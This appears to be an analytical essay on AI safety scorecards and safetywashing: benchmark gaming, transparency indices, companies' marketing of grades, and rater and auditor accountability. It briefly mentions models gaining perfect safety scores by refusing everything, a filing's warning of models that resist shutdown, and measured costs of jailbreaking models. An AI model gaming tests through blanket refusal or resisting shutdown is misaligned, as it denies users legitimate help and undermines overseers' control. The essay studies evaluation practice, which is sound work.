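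A company can improve its scores on some safety benchmarks without doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including tests of truthfulness and of ethical knowledge. Others, such as tests of bias, correlated much less, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons. A developer that trains a bigger model can therefore report "safety progress" on some benchmarks that reflects only greater general capability.

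Scores on some safety benchmarks can rise simply because a model is more capable. This matters for FLI's Index because one of its four sets of benchmarks, TrustLLM, covers truthfulness and ethics. Readers can check for this effect by comparing a model with others of similar ability. If a new model beats its predecessor on a safety benchmark by no more than its greater capability would predict, the gain is weak evidence that the developer worked on safety.

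Some newer tests better separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI measured what it would cost to reliably get each of four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. All four are highly capable, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference.

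Companies could also train on the test questions. Outsiders can't currently rule this out, since Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reports. A model can also get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests by refusing everything. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) guards against this by also testing whether models answer harmless requests. It combines four public tests with one made by Artificial Analysis, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common tricks.

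FLI reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid external testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether theirs could publish freely. The timing and scope of a commissioned review can be better warning signs than payment alone, since somebody has to cover the cost. OpenAI disclosed that some external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, too late to prevent harm during that period. Anthropic's yearly review will cover whether it followed its procedures but not whether the results were safe, so a company could pass such a review every year with a procedure that permits too much.

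### Has any company changed its behavior for a mark?

The best-documented case comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score rose by more than half in seven months and has since lost most of that gain.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Indicators | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Researchers collected it |
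| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | All companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Rewritten 100 | Seven submitted reports; researchers collected the rest |

Wan and colleagues attribute much of the 2024 rise to new disclosures. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every previously scored company disclosed something new. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points from new information. Several companies built internal processes for producing the reports.

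The index almost certainly caused this increase in disclosure, because the companies wrote the reports at the researchers' request. But this isn't gaming, because the index exists to get companies to disclose more. Some of the new points were easy to earn, such as those for confirming that a company used no human labor to create training data, but outsiders still learned something from them.

Many of the gains did not last. The researchers list six companies whose scores fell: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. These losses are hard to interpret because the indicators were rewritten. Mistral probably also lost points because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to find the information themselves. AI21 Labs kept most of its improvement, scoring 25 in 2023 and 66 in 2025.

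The five large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, companies near the bottom are the most tempted to game a scorecard, because meeting one easy criterion can lift them out of last place.

#### What it would take to show intent

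None of the evidence about FLI's Index shows that a company acted to raise its grade. Timing can easily mislead here. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all updated their frameworks in April 2026, only weeks before FLI stopped collecting evidence, but legal deadlines in the EU and several US states were also approaching, and FLI itself attributes the updates to those deadlines.

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The software had no innocent purpose, and the company admitted what it had done. Comparable proof that an AI developer is optimizing for a scorecard would be an internal message proposing a policy because it would improve the company's grade, or testimony from the people who wrote the policy.

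Readers usually don't need to know whether a company fell short on purpose. If a hotline goes unanswered, the grade for it is too high whether the company planned that or failed to staff it. Intent does matter when deciding whether to trust the company's other claims.

### Isn't a completed checklist progress anyway?

A developer could reasonably reply that meeting a good checklist is what everybody wanted. Nobody complains when restaurants clean their kitchens because inspectors are coming. A policy that a company writes for show can also become useful later, because employees can quote it and journalists can compare it with events. FLI's graders could criticize Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitment only because Anthropic had written the commitment down.

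California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a regulator may be able to enforce a promise that a company first made to look good. But a company that must follow its own framework has a reason to write a less demanding one, which may partly explain why so many thresholds are vague.

The reply is right when an item is valuable in itself, or when meeting it makes other safety work easier. Writing down how a company tests for dangerous abilities, for example, probably improves the tests. The reply fails when the item takes effort from something more important, as in Tarn's case. So a rater should ask companies not only what they have published, but also whether their total spending on safety staff and computing power has risen.

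### Making scorecards harder to game

A rater can change its indicators between editions so that companies can't prepare for a fixed list. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that launched the Stanford project, said that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. As a result, nobody can say exactly how much of the index's fall from 58 to 41 reflects lower transparency rather than different indicators. FLI chose to keep its indicators stable, which lets it track companies over time but makes its assessment easier to prepare for.

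As a compromise, a rater can keep most indicators fixed and rotate the rest. If it replaces five of 20 indicators each time, readers can still measure change on the other 15, provided it publishes the score for each indicator. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) prints every developer's score on all 100 indicators, whereas FLI publishes grades only for whole domains. A rater that rewrites its list can score the same companies once on both versions to see how much of the change comes from the new list. That is a lot of extra work, since the index's 2025 edition took the Stanford team a year with one list.

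Raters can also give more weight to verified outcomes, such as FAR.AI's measurements of how much it costs to break into a model. A company can't improve its result by publishing a document, though it could still prepare for the specific attacks if it knew them. But attackers improve, so a model that costs $300 to break this year might cost $50 next year without getting any worse. To measure this effect, the tester could attack the same old model every year, provided that its developer keeps it available. Outcome tests also can't answer some of the most important questions, such as whether a company's board would stop a profitable release.

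Unannounced checks work well for promises that outsiders can test. A rater could call a whistleblower hotline, or buy ordinary access to a model under another name and see whether it behaves as it did for official testers. But a rater has no legal right to inspect a company's offices, and companies' terms of service may forbid some tests.

Random checks make scores partly a matter of luck. Suppose Tarn fails one of 15 promises and the rater checks three at random for each edition. Tarn has a one-in-five chance of getting caught each time, so it might keep full marks for several editions and then drop although nothing at the company has changed. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter neglect. If leaving the hotline unanswered saves Tarn one unit of effort, Tarn still gains by neglecting it unless it expects to lose more than five units' worth of reputation when caught.

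Finally, a rater can withdraw marks when a company reverses a commitment. This stops companies from keeping credit for promises they later drop, but a harsh penalty would discourage them from making promises at all. It would also punish a company that openly rewrites its policy more than one that quietly ignores it. Grades would become harder to compare, because two companies with identical practices could get different marks if one had reversed a past commitment.

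Delaying the credit would avoid most of these problems. A company might get a quarter of the marks for signing a pledge and the rest once it has published evidence of keeping it for two editions of the scorecard. A company that later backed out would lose the marks but score no worse than one that had never signed. The rater could list reversals next to the grade, with dates and the old and new wording, which would keep scores comparable from year to year.

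## Judging what a company claims from a good grade

A company that earns its grade honestly can still mislead people with it, because most people who see its advertising will never read the scorecard.

### Where the word "safety-washing" comes from

The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", Jay Westerveld's name for practices such as hotel notices that ask guests to reuse towels for the environment's sake while the hotel saves on laundry. Scholl (2022) proposed it for AI in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. His main example of greenwashing was Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve, which costs little to run but appears in millions of dollars' worth of television advertising. Scholl popularized the word more than he invented it, since a commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics work in 2018. He also didn't think that washing required bad motives, and guessed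 that the towel notices do a little good and that some of the people who put them up care about water. Two years later, Ren and colleagues used the same title for their paper on safety benchmarks.

According to *Beware safety washing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a company that can get a reputation for safety without doing the work has less reason to do it. A commenter objected that anyone can measure a factory's carbon emissions, but people disagree about how to make AI safe, so the term "safety washing" could become a "bludgeon" against those with a different view of safety. The essay's author accepted the point.

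Claims about grades mostly escape this objection. Nobody needs a theory of AI safety to compare an advertisement with the scorecard it cites.

### How a grade becomes a credential

People usually drop some of a grade's qualifications each time they repeat it. The first three steps below happened to Anthropic's Summer 2026 result, and the last is invented.

1. **The finding.** Seven graders gave Anthropic a C+ for its conduct up to 3 June 2026, with a D+ for existential safety.
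2. **The rank.** Anthropic came first. This is true, but it leaves out the C+.
3. **The headline.** Anthropic is "the safest AI company in the world". Nine graded companies have become the whole world, and a grade for conduct has become a verdict on safety.
4. **The credential.** A hospital asks whether a chatbot will leak patient records, and a salesperson mentions the ranking. A recruiter uses it to reassure a worried engineer, and a lobbyist tells a senator that the best company doesn't need regulating. The graders considered none of these questions.

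The wording in the third step comes from the opening sentence of Krishan's article. He put "safest" in quotation marks in his title and gave the C+ two paragraphs later, so anyone who read on would have learned the grade. Axios, by contrast, put first place and "only a C+" in the same sentence, and Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported Anthropic's top score alongside the whole industry's failure on existential threats.

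A rater's mistakes spread in the same way. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in its two-page summary that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, and Krishan repeated this. The statement is true, but it suggests that some company got a C-, when the highest grade in FLI's table is a D+.

### Relative and absolute readings

FLI's Index gives each company a relative result, its rank among the companies listed, and an absolute one, a letter grade measured against a fixed standard.

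A company can rank high and still have a poor grade. FLI reports that Anthropic leads five of the six domains, including Existential Safety. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that it leads the industry in existential safety, even though its grade there is a D+. A company can also rise in rank without improving, as Meta would have done this summer because its competitors' scores fell.

Even FLI's president, Max Tegmark, has mixed up the two readings. He told Krishan it was an interesting question whether the top three are "good at safety" because they are American or because they are the richest. His institute had just given two of the three a C, and in the same interview he said AI companies were sprinting toward a cliff.

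The relative reading suits a buyer choosing among the nine companies, but someone deciding whether any of them is ready to build more powerful systems needs the absolute reading.

### Anthropic and the strike on a school in Minab

Krishan contrasted Anthropic's first place with a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls on the first day of the war. He credits the Washington Post with first reporting a link between the strike and Anthropic's technology. Fortune (2026) described the military's wider use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, as reported but unconfirmed.

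| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A strike on the school killed around 120 girls | Krishan gives the number, and FLI refers to "mass civilian deaths" |
| The US military used Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in the war | Press reports |
| Claude helped to select the school as a target | An allegation that nobody has established publicly |
| Claude made an error that led to the strike | No public evidence |
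| Using Claude this way would break Anthropic's rules | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies it |

Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He said even such a use would not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Those red lines rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but not help with choosing targets. In February, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, and it lost the contract. Sabina Nong, who led FLI's collection of evidence, told Krishan that the weakness of these limits is that they cover types of use and not results. If Claude had made a mistake in Minab, she said, the mistake would not have crossed a red line.

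The Index can't settle whether Claude was involved in the strike, because FLI's panel criticized Anthropic over a "reported link" and did not investigate the strike itself. Citing the Index as proof of Claude's involvement therefore counts the press reports twice. Anthropic's first place doesn't clear the company either, because it could have the best published policies of the nine and still have supplied a system that helped to target a school.

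### IBM and the Stanford index

IBM's marketing shows what happens to a score once a company starts to use it. IBM came fourth in the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose, and first in the 2025 edition. It has used both results to promote Granite, its family of language models:

- A sponsored article for government buyers on GovTech gave IBM's 2024 score of 64% and added that "only three of the models surveyed" did better. It also called Granite the "clear leader" in risk mitigations.
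- At the launch of Granite 3.0, an IBM program director, Kate Soule, mentioned the models' high rating from Stanford while describing IBM's commitment to responsible AI, according to *IBM unveils Granite 3.0 AI models with focus on transparency and safety*.
- An IBM announcement of a certificate for how it manages Granite advertised a "top five rank" on the index.
- After the 2025 edition, an IBM article reported a score of 95%, which was 23 points ahead of the runner-up. Its headline was "How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI".
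- IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* claims the "number one spot" and mentions the certificate in the same sentence.

The numbers appear accurate, but "responsible AI" covers much more than disclosure. One question in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* asks for the five largest sources of customer usage data in a model's training. IBM replied that it doesn't use customers' prompts to train Granite, and got the point. Because the index rewards disclosure, a company that trained on its customers' prompts and listed the sources should get the point too. Similarly, IBM's lead in risk mitigations means that it explained its precautions most fully, not necessarily that they worked best.

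A company with a mediocre score and a good rank can also advertise only the rank. IBM's certificate announcement gave its rank and left out its score of 64, while its later article put its score of 95 in the first sentence.

A more modest use of the index is to help buyers think of questions for suppliers, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) suggests. A law firm that wants AI to summarize contracts, for example, should ask how the supplier stores them.

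#### Checking other companies

IBM isn't one of the nine developers in FLI's Index, so its marketing doesn't show how those nine use their grades. To see how one of them does, a reader can search its website for the raters' names, then look at Google's and Meta's public advertising libraries. The reader can also check the written testimony that congressional committees publish, and search company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission's free tool.

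It also helps to know where a company gains by looking safe. *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* reproduces a complaint in which Anthropic told a court that its main principle is that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest and most responsible. Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for holding that principle, and a high rank from outside experts would support its case.

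Companies have more mixed incentives in investor documents, because a company that lists its shares in the US can be liable for misleading statements and omissions. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that resist being shut down. An expert on listings told CBS that long lists of risks are common. But the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. Both descriptions could be accurate, since most of the 93 pages may concern ordinary business risks.

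### Five questions to ask about a claim

A reader can test any claim about a grade by checking whether it includes:

1. the edition
2. the grade or score, as well as the rank
3. what the rater measured
4. the company's weakest areas
5. the limits that the rater itself stated

In its certificate announcement, IBM claimed a "top five rank" for Granite on Stanford's transparency index and said it had beaten "nearly all" of the big developers. The table applies the questions to that claim.

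| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Edition | Missing. It must be the one from May 2024, because IBM came first in the next. |
| Grade | Missing. IBM scored 64 out of 100. |
| What the rater measured | Partly there. The index's name includes "transparency", but IBM's heading is about "open and responsible AI". |
| Weakest areas | Missing. IBM got 100% in three categories, so it must have scored below 64% in others. |
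| Stated limits | Missing. For example, IBM prepared the report that the researchers scored. |

"Nearly all" also somewhat overstates the result. The edition covered 14 companies and three scored higher than IBM, so IBM beat at most ten of the other 13.

A claim that passes can be short. Anthropic could write: "We received a C+, the highest grade of nine developers, in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which assesses company practices, not individual models. We received a D+ for existential safety. The institute does not verify companies' statements."

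Even a complete claim is only a starting point for a buyer. eWeek recommends asking suppliers for current test results, their procedures for handling incidents, and an explanation of any important change to their safety commitments.

### Do low grades prevent misuse?

FLI's grades are probably too low to advertise. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, wrote that companies would not want to display FLI's report card. IBM could advertise its 95 on another scorecard, but FLI has never given any company an overall grade above a C+.

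But a company can quote praise from the scorecard instead of its overall grade. FLI's website lists "progress highlights" for six of the nine companies, in language a company could use in its marketing. Anthropic's include "industry-leading transparency", and OpenAI's include "strong external testing". FLI probably means to encourage good behavior, but it could make selective quotation harder by putting the domain grade in each highlight.

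Low grades may also do companies very little harm. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's essay, SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while the company's value rose by more than $900 billion. The scores are worth checking with SaferAI. The rise in value is consistent with Anthropic's funding rounds, but it doesn't prove that investors ignored the score, because Anthropic's fast revenue growth might have outweighed any effect.

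### Does a ranking make the industry look acceptable?

A ranking puts some company first even if every company on it is dangerous. A critic could argue that grading developers therefore shifts the question from whether anyone should build these systems to who builds them best. One commenter on *Beware safety washing* made a similar complaint about the safety teams inside large AI companies, writing that people worried about extinction had been "far too placated" by them and should push for a moratorium instead.

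FLI has a reasonable answer, since it grades against an absolute standard and can fail every company. It gave six of the nine companies an F for existential safety and published its graders' harshest remarks next to the grades. Tegmark also told Kulp that he wants an "FDA for AI", under which a company would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it, however well the company ranked against its competitors.

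The answer depends on whether FLI keeps its standard fixed. Another commenter on the same essay, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, reported that big companies' involvement seemed to have weakened its standards and led to more weak certificates, and that relative, flexible certificates were especially vulnerable. If FLI graded on a curve, some company would get an A every year, no matter how little the companies did.

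Evaluators also worry about making companies look safer than they are. METR once published a post partly to correct the impression that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if something were seriously wrong. It had done its early work under nondisclosure agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation. A METR staff member later said in an online discussion that the organization didn't want to "accidentally safety-wash". Raters face a greater risk of this because a letter grade is easier to quote than a test report.

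### What the law covers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. Its endorsement guides cover any advertising message that consumers would take as the opinion or findings of someone other than the advertiser, which would include a grade. An advertiser may not reword an endorsement or take it out of context in a way that distorts the endorser's view. It may use an expert's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe that the expert still holds that view, so advertising an old grade can conflict with the guides.

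A company that advertised that FLI's panel vouched for its safety would have trouble under these rules. The Index's page quotes one panelist, Stuart Russell, as saying that companies plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". EU law goes further and bans traders outright from claiming that a public or private body has approved or endorsed a product when it has not. An FLI grade isn't an approval, so a label such as "FLI-approved" would be false.

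Vague claims are harder to challenge. Anybody can check whether IBM holds the "number one spot", but a court may treat "a leader in responsible AI" as ordinary boasting that no buyer would take literally. The FTC's guides on environmental advertising warn against unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly" because buyers read too much into them. The same approach would work for "safe" and "responsible" AI.

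Advertising rules also do little about lobbying. Lying to Congress is a crime, but a company can truthfully tell a committee that it ranked first without mentioning its C+. A legislator who hears such a claim can ask for the company's lowest domain grade.

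## Holding rating organizations accountable for their methods

Advertising law can stop a company from misquoting a grade, but no regulator checks whether the rater awarded the right one. A rater has to earn trust by showing its work and letting other people find fault with it, including the companies it marks down. It owes its readers and those companies at least seven things:

1. criteria and evidence that anybody can read
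2. a conflict-of-interest declaration from each grader
3. a chance for companies to correct factual errors before publication
4. a public log of corrections made afterwards
5. an appeal that somebody other than the original graders decides
6. a measure of how far the graders disagreed
7. a review of the method by outsiders

The corrections and appeals mostly protect companies, which can lose customers or recruits over a rater's mistake. The conflict declarations and the measure of disagreement mostly protect readers, who can't tell from a letter grade alone how reliable it is.

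### How the main raters compare

"Not established" in this table leaves the question open, since a rater may have a procedure that it hasn't publicized.

| What the rater owes | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Stanford index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and evidence | Publishes both, with companies' survey answers | Publishes its method, with 65 criteria | Publishes detailed assessments | Publishes its 100 indicators, with every company's score on each in 2024 |
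| Conflict declarations | One statement covering the whole panel | Not established; one essay says it has no disclosure policy | Not established | Disclosed a researcher's move to Google |
| Corrections before publication | Survey only; no described step for checking the grading sheets | Not established | Not established | Let companies contest draft scores in 2023 |
| Corrections log | None on the Index's page, which gives an email address | Not established | Not established | Not established |
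| Appeals | None on the Index's page | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Measure of disagreement | None; individual marks are confidential | Not established | One assessor, so nothing to measure | Two researchers agreed on about 85% of initial scores in 2023 |
| Outside review of the method | None described | Not established | Not established | Publishes its method in research papers that other academics can criticize |

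A reader could fill most of the gaps by emailing each rater to ask about the seven items, and a rater that campaigns for openness at AI companies would find it awkward not to reply.

The Stanford team has the best-documented process of the four, partly because yes-or-no indicators are easier to check than letter grades. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes nearly everything its graders read but very little about how each of them graded it. FLI writes in its summary that reviewers gave written justifications, but in its method section it writes only that they could, so some grades may have no written explanation. If FLI published every justification without the grader's name, readers could see which grades were explained.

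### Correcting mistakes before and after publication

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives an email address for "feedback and corrections" on the Index's page, but lists no corrections there. The Summer 2026 edition needs such a list. Its full report gives OpenAI both a C and a C+, and introduces "eight companies" before naming nine, though the web page has the right number. The appendix's copy of the survey asks about each company's most capable public model, then lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. FLI probably carried that list over from the previous edition, because OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

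None of these errors changed a grade. But a journalist who copied the wrong grade for OpenAI has no easy way to find out, and readers can't tell which errors FLI knows about. A useful log entry would give the date, the old and new wording, and whether any grade changed.

It's better to catch errors earlier. FLI's survey lets companies supply evidence, but FLI describes no step where companies check what its staff have written about them. The graders received their sheets on 3 June, the day evidence collection closed, so companies had no time to check the final version first. A two-week check might have produced an explanation for the missing zero in Google DeepMind's benchmark average.

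*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for auditors, who would see companies' confidential information. Companies would get fixed opportunities to correct factual errors in a draft, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record their responses so readers could see what companies objected to and what the auditor did about it.

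A rater should be more cautious than this, because it usually has no contract with the company and no standard terms to rely on. It can show each company only the facts about that company and withhold the grade, because companies that see a draft grade will argue about it. It can also require replies to be in writing, with documents attached.

Appeals need similar limits. Suppose the invented developer Tarn gets a D for governance and makes three complaints:

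| Tarn's complaint | What the rater should do |
|---|---|
| The rater missed a whistleblowing policy that was online before the cutoff | Ask the graders to mark Tarn again and log the correction |
| The rater ignored a policy that Tarn published after the cutoff | Leave the grade and consider the policy in the next edition |
| The rater gave whistleblowing too much weight | Leave the grade and publish Tarn's objection beside it |

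If Tarn and the rater can't agree on whether the policy was online in time, a third party should decide. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for such disputes, as long as it does not seriously delay the audit. A rater could publish on schedule and label the grade as under appeal. Raters could also share a small appeals panel to avoid each paying for its own.

### Would FLI pass its own survey?

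The published answers to FLI's new questions about evaluators' financial, governance and commercial ties come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI said it had none of these ties with METR or with the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies. It said Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio had no governance ties to it, but did not list them as free of financial ties or commercial dependence, which suggests that it pays them. OpenAI also gives evaluators free credits to use its models, which it does not consider a financial incentive. Google DeepMind was vaguer. It said it pays evaluators for their time, checks their independence and never makes payment conditional on their conclusions.

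The same questions are easy to put to FLI:

| Question | What FLI has published about its graders |
|---|---|
| Does FLI have financial ties to them? | They volunteered, but Sneha Revanur's biography omits FLI's grant to her organization, Encode. |
| Do they have governance ties to FLI? | No individual declarations |
| Do they depend on FLI's money? | Nothing on how much of a grader's research budget, or of an organization's income, comes from FLI |
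| Do they have ties to the rated companies? | Only the statement covering the whole panel |

OpenAI has therefore given a more specific account of its evaluators than FLI has of its graders. OpenAI's account includes names, but it is incomplete and outsiders cannot fully verify it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) is meant to protect FLI when it considers a deal that might benefit one of its own people, so the policy's procedure may never apply when FLI produces the Index.

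The policy defines an interested person as a director, officer, committee member or staff member, which leaves out the volunteer graders. Only directors, officers and committee members have a duty to report a conflict to the board, so the policy states no procedure for the employees who gather the evidence and score companies' whistleblowing policies. One general sentence might cover graders, since it bars any individual "associated with" FLI from using a position to further outside interests, but it doesn't require anybody to declare those interests.

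A one-page form for each grader would solve most of this. It could cover the past four years and ask about:

- shares in a graded company or one of its competitors
- paid work, research money or free model access from a graded company
- job offers from a graded company, or talks about one
- grants from the rater, to the grader or the grader's organization
- lawsuits and public campaigns against a graded company

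Encode's conflict with OpenAI shows why the form should list disputes. In 2024 Encode supported Elon Musk's request for a court to block OpenAI's restructuring, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in the same litigation. Revanur may well judge OpenAI fairly, but readers of her panel's grades should know about the dispute.

### Two panels with the same average

FLI publishes the average of its graders' marks, which can hide wide disagreement among them. Suppose two panels of seven each grade Tarn's safety framework on FLI's scale. If one panel gives seven Cs and the other gives three As, one C and three Fs, both panels average a C.

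| | Marks | Average | Published grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | C-, C, C, C, C, C, C+ | 2.0 | C | 0.17 |
| Panel B | F, F, D, C, B, A, A | 2.0 | C | 1.73 |

The standard deviation measures roughly how far the marks lie from their average. Panel A agrees that Tarn's framework is mediocre. Two graders on Panel B think the framework is worthless, two think it is excellent, and only one would have given it the grade the rater published.

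Panel B's grade is also much less stable. If each panel is a sample of the experts the rater might have invited, the standard error of its average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of seven, which is 0.07 for Panel A and 0.65 for Panel B. Another panel drawn from the same divided group of experts could easily have given Tarn anything from a D+ to a C+. Removing one grader from Panel B would move its average to between 1.67 and 2.33, which covers the same range of letters. Panel A's average would stay between 1.95 and 2.05.

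The graders may have disagreed because they read the same evidence differently, in which case FLI should make its sheets clearer. Or they may have agreed on the facts but weighted them differently, which FLI allows because it sets no weights within a domain. FLI acknowledges that graders' backgrounds shape their judgments and that giving experts discretion can make them less consistent. It could find the cause by asking two graders to mark every indicator in one domain separately. If their marks matched but their domain grades did not, the cause would be how they weighted the indicators.

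Yes-or-no scorecards need a different measure, such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. Kappa is 1 when two scorers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. If chance agreement is 50%, the 75.6% initial agreement in the White House commitments study gives a kappa of (75.6 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or about 0.51, and the Stanford team's 85% in 2023 gives 0.70.

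### Should graders' marks stay confidential?

Rating organizations have good reasons not to reveal which grader gave which mark. A professor may need a company's computing credits or want her students to get jobs there, and a grader in Beijing may have to think about how officials would react to a harsh mark for a Chinese company. If companies knew who the harsh graders were, they could put pressure on them or try to have them replaced. Academic journals often keep reviewers anonymous for similar reasons.

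However, secrecy also protects careless and biased graders. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Signing puts an auditor's reputation at stake, while a grader who marks Anthropic up out of friendship risks nothing if nobody can see the mark.

FLI can get some of both benefits by publishing each company's lowest mark, highest mark and standard deviation in each domain. This could still expose a grader in a domain with few graders. If only four people graded a domain and one of them often attacks Meta in public, readers would probably guess who gave Meta an F. For domains with few graders, FLI could publish only the standard deviation and give the full marks to an outside statistician, who would look for favoritism and report the conclusion without names.

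FLI has a good case for withholding names, but I can't find a comparable case for withholding the amount of disagreement.

### Standards proposed for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for independent auditors to check AI companies' safety claims against non-public information, and proposes rules to keep those auditors independent. Its dozens of authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it, include FLI grader Robert Trager and staff from SaferAI, METR and Stanford.

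Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in a company they audit. Everyone else on the audit should only have to disclose their shares, because many AI experts own stock in AI companies and excluding all of them might leave too few qualified people. More detailed standards would have to cover indirect holdings, such as shares held through a diversified fund.

No audit firm should depend materially on one client. Other industries often limit the fees from any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers.

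Auditors' pay should not depend on their findings, but this is not enough, because an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the client. The paper calls for research into other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. It also calls for firms to separate auditing from consulting, for people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction, and for public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

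One proposal for enforcement is an oversight body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and revoke their credentials for serious failures.

#### Which standards fit a scorecard?

The payment rules matter less for FLI, because its graders are unpaid and it refuses money from developers. The rules on shares and public registers fit a scorecard well, provided they also cover shares in a graded company's competitors.

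Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusion should expire when the facts behind it change, for example when a company releases a new model or changes its safeguards. A similar warning would improve most scorecards with little effort. On AI Lab Watch, the label "last checked 15 months ago" would be more informative to a reader in December 2026 than the score. FLI could flag any domain where a major event has happened since its cutoff, without changing the grade.

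The paper also recommends that auditors register their questions and standards of success before seeing results, so that they can't adjust the test to get the answer they want. FLI comes close to this because it carries most of its indicators over between editions, but companies can more easily game a list they know in advance. A rater could solve this by filing the complete list with an outside body before collecting evidence, and publishing it only when the grades come out.

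One auditing standard, deep access to internal records, doesn't transfer to scorecards. Brundage and colleagues consider public information valuable but insufficient for assurance. FLI can follow every procedural rule on the list and still have to take companies' official reports on trust. Better procedures would make its grades reflect the public evidence more fairly, but they wouldn't help if a company lied in its safety report.

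### The new laws on AI auditors

California became the first state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework". Neither law requires developers to get an audit.

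AB 1405, which is Chapter 178 of the state's 2026 statutes according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a mandatory register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must:

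- refuse an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity
- never evaluate their own earlier work
- keep anyone off the audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months
- describe the audit's limitations in a signed report
- keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years

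The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

The rule on interests is broader than the checklist question on simultaneous employment, which did not cover a METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. Job talks are arguably an "employment or other interest" that could impair objectivity, so a registered auditor in the same position would have trouble keeping such an evaluator on the audit.

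SB 813 adds a voluntary tier in which an auditor that proves its expertise can become an Independent Verification Organization. It must then report every year on its methods, governance changes and any funding relevant to its independence. If somebody sues an AI company over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit under the law as relevant to the case, though not conclusive. This gives companies a reason to buy audits, and gives some a reason to look for lenient auditors.

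#### Do these rules reach a scorecard?

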